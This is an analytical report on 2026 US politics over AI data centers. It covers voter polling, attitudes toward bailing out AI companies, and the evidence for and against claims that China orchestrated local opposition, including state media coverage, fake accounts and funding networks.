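Voters cared more about electricity bills than geopolitics. Lundry cites a survey of 1,952 registered voters that TrueDot.ai conducted on October 29 and OpenAI paid for. When asked what worried them about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid, and 13 percent water use. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people in northern Florida brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door.

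### Whether data centers decided the election

More than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. About 90 percent said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. In the OpenAI-funded survey, only 3 percent called data centers the most important issue. Both polls' results can be correct, because voters could name many factors in NBC's poll but only one issue in the OpenAI-funded survey.

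An experiment in the OpenAI-funded survey shows how easily question wording changes such numbers. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said that data centers had influenced their vote. People are more likely to say that an issue influenced them when the question assumes it did. OpenAI has an interest in the lower figure, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference convincing.

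Candidates in both parties took opposition to data centers seriously. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after running ads that called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Lundry reports that a memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee had described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. This correlation doesn't show that the issue changed votes, since Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers in the first place.

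### Whether people would pay for a rescue

No major pollster appears to have asked Americans directly whether taxpayers should rescue AI companies. The nearest evidence is about taxing and regulating them. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to select any of seven AI policies they would request from state or federal officials. The most popular choice, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay a dividend to all Americans. Only 8.7 percent wanted the government to do nothing. People who want AI companies to pay the public are unlikely to welcome a bailout, but that is an inference, and 60 percent of respondents did not choose the tax.

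Voters in Perry, Ohio, decided something closer to the question on November 3, when 87 percent approved the bond requirement. A bond is a company's financial guarantee to protect the public, so these voters asked for the opposite of a government backstop. But this was a single local vote on a tax break, and nobody told them that the national economy or the race with China depended on the outcome.

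Polls on the 2008 bank rescue show how much wording could matter. That September, Pew described the plan as potentially investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57 percent said it was the right thing to do. A Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg poll from about the same time asked about using taxpayers' dollars to rescue ailing private firms, and 55 percent said that was not the government's responsibility. A pollster today could get similarly different answers by asking about "keeping America's AI infrastructure out of Chinese hands" or about "bailing out technology billionaires".

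### Opposition to bailouts on the left and right

Left-wing critics of AI bailouts mainly object that the public would bear the losses while investors kept the profits. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* urges the federal government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout. In Texas, critics made the same complaint about an existing tax break. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race there, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost close to $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

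Conservatives such as Horowitz object more to the government protecting companies from the market, and David Sacks also cited competition when he ruled out a bailout. Both sides oppose a rescue but disagree on what should happen instead. Sanders is open to partial public ownership of AI companies, which Sacks opposes. Many on the left want strict rules for data centers even without public money, while many conservatives want faster permits. An offer of aid in exchange for shares could therefore divide the opponents, since some on the left might accept terms that the right would reject.

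Opposition of this kind gave way quickly in 2008. On September 29 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system by 228 votes to 205, with many members of both parties opposed. Stocks fell sharply that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. Members had become more afraid of what would happen without a rescue, though they liked the banks no better. Supporters of an AI bailout could appeal to the same fear of a crash and to fear of China.

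## The claim that opposition to data centers serves China

In 2026 some supporters of data centers stopped warning only that China would gain from local opposition and began to say that China was behind it. This accusation combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- China benefits when American data centers open late. Figures on both countries' computing power can test this.
- Chinese state media criticize American data centers. Anyone can check what they publish.
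- People working for China secretly post against data centers or pay their opponents. Proof would have to come from account data, financial records or witnesses.
- These efforts caused the opposition or made it much larger. Someone would have to show that it would be weaker without them.

The claim that opposition to data centers serves China is partly true, since delays can shrink the American lead in AI even if no project moves to China. But China would also benefit from a shortage of electrical transformers in the United States, so the fact that it benefits from a delay is not evidence that it arranged the delay.

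### Who made the accusation

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is behind Stratos, a data center planned for 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. After officials approved it in May, he said on Fox News that his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that he named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a consultancy, Elevate Strategies. The same month, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money" (political money from undisclosed donors).

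The main document behind the accusation is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, used to write speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Lyman blames Chinese and Russian state media, the foundations of European billionaires, and nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai.

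Lyman also points to a panel that Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April, where two of the four speakers were Chinese academics with government posts. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, uses the same example. But Sanders had introduced his bill for a national moratorium a month before the panel, so the panel cannot explain the bill.

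Republicans in Congress relied heavily on Lyman's work. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* notes that House Republicans referred to it when they asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing in June. Senator Cotton's office published a letter that cited it and asked the Justice Department to investigate, and Representative Gooden's office (2026) published another in July. Because all three letters draw on Lyman's work, they are not independent findings.

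*China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that in September two House committee chairmen urged the tax authority to examine nonprofits with links to China. President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against data centers that pleased only China. Two days later, *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports, the Justice Department warned people that they could face prosecution if they publicly furthered a foreign power's goals without notifying the government. The warning did not mention data centers. The law on foreign agents covers people who act at a foreign power's request or under its direction, so agreeing with Beijing about electricity bills does not make someone a foreign agent.

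### What Chinese state media publish

The second claim is true. Lyman cites a video from the broadcaster CGTN blaming data centers for higher energy prices, and a China Daily article about "skyrocketing" American bills. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a study by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, counts roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026. About 46 Chinese articles, fewer than two a week, contrasted China's success in building computing power with American failure.

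Most of this material was not false. Grayson Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found that nearly every example translated, reposted or repackaged the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea did not dispute this and told him that foreign actors had probably realized they did not need to invent things.

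Lyman is right that Beijing subsidizes its own data centers while its English-language outlets warn Americans about theirs. That is a good reason to doubt the outlets' motives, but it is little evidence of how many Americans read them. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting Chinese data centers.

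### Fake accounts

There is also good evidence of covert posting. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The operators of the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They wrote their instructions in Chinese, posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher household bills. Fake accounts then posted these on X, next to links to genuine news stories.

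The second group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and most of its posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI also found no evidence that the data center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. This finding is more credible because OpenAI needs data centers and could have benefited from describing the campaign as more successful.

Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that X said in August it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting about AI and energy in a manipulative way. The count does not measure how many people saw the posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has large AI data centers of his own.

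Other foreign accounts have no known connection to China. Alethea found people in Bangladesh running Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" that were full of AI-generated pictures attacking data centers. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* counts hundreds of similar pages and treats them as spam about whatever is worrying Americans at the time. The most elaborate fabrications in Alethea's study came from a Russian operation and targeted a data center in Armenia.

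### Money on both sides

O'Leary called his evidence of Chinese funding in Utah "irrefutable", then acknowledged in June that he had "no evidence", according to KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026). Alliance for a Better Utah said he had claimed that the Chinese Communist Party was sending millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, which was typical of the past decade. Those records are too old to rule out a gift in 2026. Elevate Strategies said that nobody, including any foreign government, pays for its posts.

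A state senator who had shared the claim apologized, saying "I was duped". O'Leary was sued for defamation, and his lawyers argued that no "reasonable viewer" took his statements as fact, according to *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims* (Banta, 2026). Another Utah resident has since sued him and Fox News, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*.

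The larger sums in the debate are better documented. Lyman took his figure for Singham's donations from a Fox News review. Columbia Gorge News reported on a study of foreign donors by the American Energy Institute, and Fox News reported on research by Power the Future. Both groups favor data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) and *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describe two linked organizations that are also on that side, the political fund Leading the Future and the nonprofit Build American AI.

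| Sum | Who gave it | Who received it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $278 million, 2017–2023 | Neville Roy Singham | Six left-wing US nonprofits | How much they spent on opposing data centers |
| Over $39 million | Foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish | 12 groups that oppose data centers | How much they spent on other causes |
| Over $13 million | Environmental donors | Three funds, including the Sierra Club Foundation | Whether the donors had data centers in mind |
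| Over $125 million | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Joe Lonsdale, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others | Leading the Future | How much it will spend on data centers |
| About $50 million in hand | Undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Who the donors are |

Singham's network is the closest anyone has come to finding a financial link between data center opponents and China. The network does oppose American data centers. In January, CodePink, an antiwar group it has helped fund, published an article attacking Meta's sites in Louisiana and Wyoming. But most of Lyman's examples from the network's think tank, Tricontinental, concern export controls on chips.

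Lyman also does not trace the money to the Chinese government. One of the nonprofits says that Singham sold his company and gave away most of his wealth, and he has denied taking orders from any government. Cotton called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster", a phrase that Lyman quotes from an Indian police charge sheet about a news site. The charge sheet is an accusation, not a court's finding. Several of the groups Lyman names have denied any Chinese funding or involvement. Lyman acknowledged in May that no organization in the network had faced charges as a foreign agent or lost its tax exemption. Investigators might still find payments or instructions that outsiders cannot see.

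European donations are "foreign-sourced," as Burgum puts it, but they don't support O'Leary's claim about China. Jay Richards (2026), a vice president at Heritage, writes in *America Won’t Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* that foreign donors, many of them in Europe, spent the $39 million on the campaigns against data centers. But the American Energy Institute found only that the 12 groups had received the money, and a group that opposes data centers may spend most of its budget on other work. Lyman tries to connect one European donor to Beijing by citing grants meant to reduce emissions from China's overseas building projects, but these are very weak evidence of a wish to stop data centers in Ohio.

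If anonymous donors are a reason for suspicion, they are a reason to suspect Build American AI too, since it does not have to name its donors. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, calls it a dark money group and ties it to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and to Brockman and his wife, Anna. Its campaign began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the group had earlier spent $500,000–600,000 on advertisements asking people to help American AI "beat China" by giving their contact details, or about $1.00–1.20 for each of the 500,000 supporters it then claimed. Many of those supporters may sincerely agree with the group, just as people who read a foundation-funded leaflet may sincerely dislike data centers.

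Some people who make the accusation also argue for building data centers. The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that there might be a Chinese-funded campaign against data centers. In August he published six arguments in favor of them, which Jensen Huang shared. *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) lists the arguments as water, taxes, jobs, power, the environment and the benefits to struggling towns, and none of them is about China.

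### Whether foreign efforts caused the opposition

The fourth claim has the least support. Alethea wrote in its study that foreign governments "did not create this grievance", but warned that permits could stall if their activity continues. The company told Grayson Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that it would be "dishonest" to suggest otherwise. OpenAI's head of threat investigations said that the debate existed before the Chinese operation tried to interfere in it.

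Opposition to data centers grew while some of the fake accounts were active. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites Heatmap polls in which voters split evenly on a nearby data center in August 2025 but opposed one by 71 percent to 21 in May 2026. Posts that almost nobody answered are a poor explanation for such a large change. Masley, who does not oppose data centers, attributes it to American news coverage, social media and ordinary disputes over land.

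Lyman's second report is the best attempt to show real effects. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, a summary of his findings, counts 21 local campaigns by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small far-left party that shares leaders with some groups Singham funds. Lyman associates the campaigns with ten moratoria, one ban, four canceled projects and about $23.6 billion of stalled investment. His first report had already counted at least 54 local moratoria, so the party would account for less than a fifth of them even if it had caused all ten. It was probably only partly responsible, because other residents also campaigned in those places. A fair test would compare those places with similar towns where the party was absent.

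Many opponents are also unlikely to follow a Marxist party, since most Republicans oppose having a data center in their community. Collins (2026) writes in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans head 55 percent of the opposition. The New American, a right-wing magazine, says left-wing billionaires may be exploiting the resistance but defends it as legitimate. About 4,000 people filed formal objections over water in Box Elder County, a remote and conservative area. O'Leary agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its original size after the president of Utah's Republican-controlled Senate raised concerns.

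Linvill said of the search for a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out that China was secretly paying influencers, but saw no need for it to, since real people were already making the case against data centers. Even Owen, who believes Chinese actors have aggressively amplified the opposition, expects their propaganda to make American construction more costly but not to stop it.

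### Objections that remain whoever repeats them

Even if China had paid for every leaflet in Box Elder County, residents would still need to know how much water Stratos would use and where it would come from. O'Leary could use those figures to refute the leaflets if they were wrong, but if they were right, the water would be just as scarce regardless of who funded them. One cartoon from the Chinese operation that OpenAI found was based on a regional newspaper's report about the prices a grid operator pays to have power plants available. Anyone can check those prices without knowing who drew the cartoon. Likewise, the industry's profits do not make its warnings about China false.

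Foreign involvement does matter when the number of objectors is used as evidence of local opinion. Comments from fake accounts don't show what a county's residents want, and neither does a petition signed by people who live elsewhere. Officials can check that commenters and signers are residents, and can require campaigns for and against a project to name their donors. Secret foreign payments that broke the law would also deserve prosecution. These measures would not resolve disputes about the project itself, such as who should pay for a new power line.
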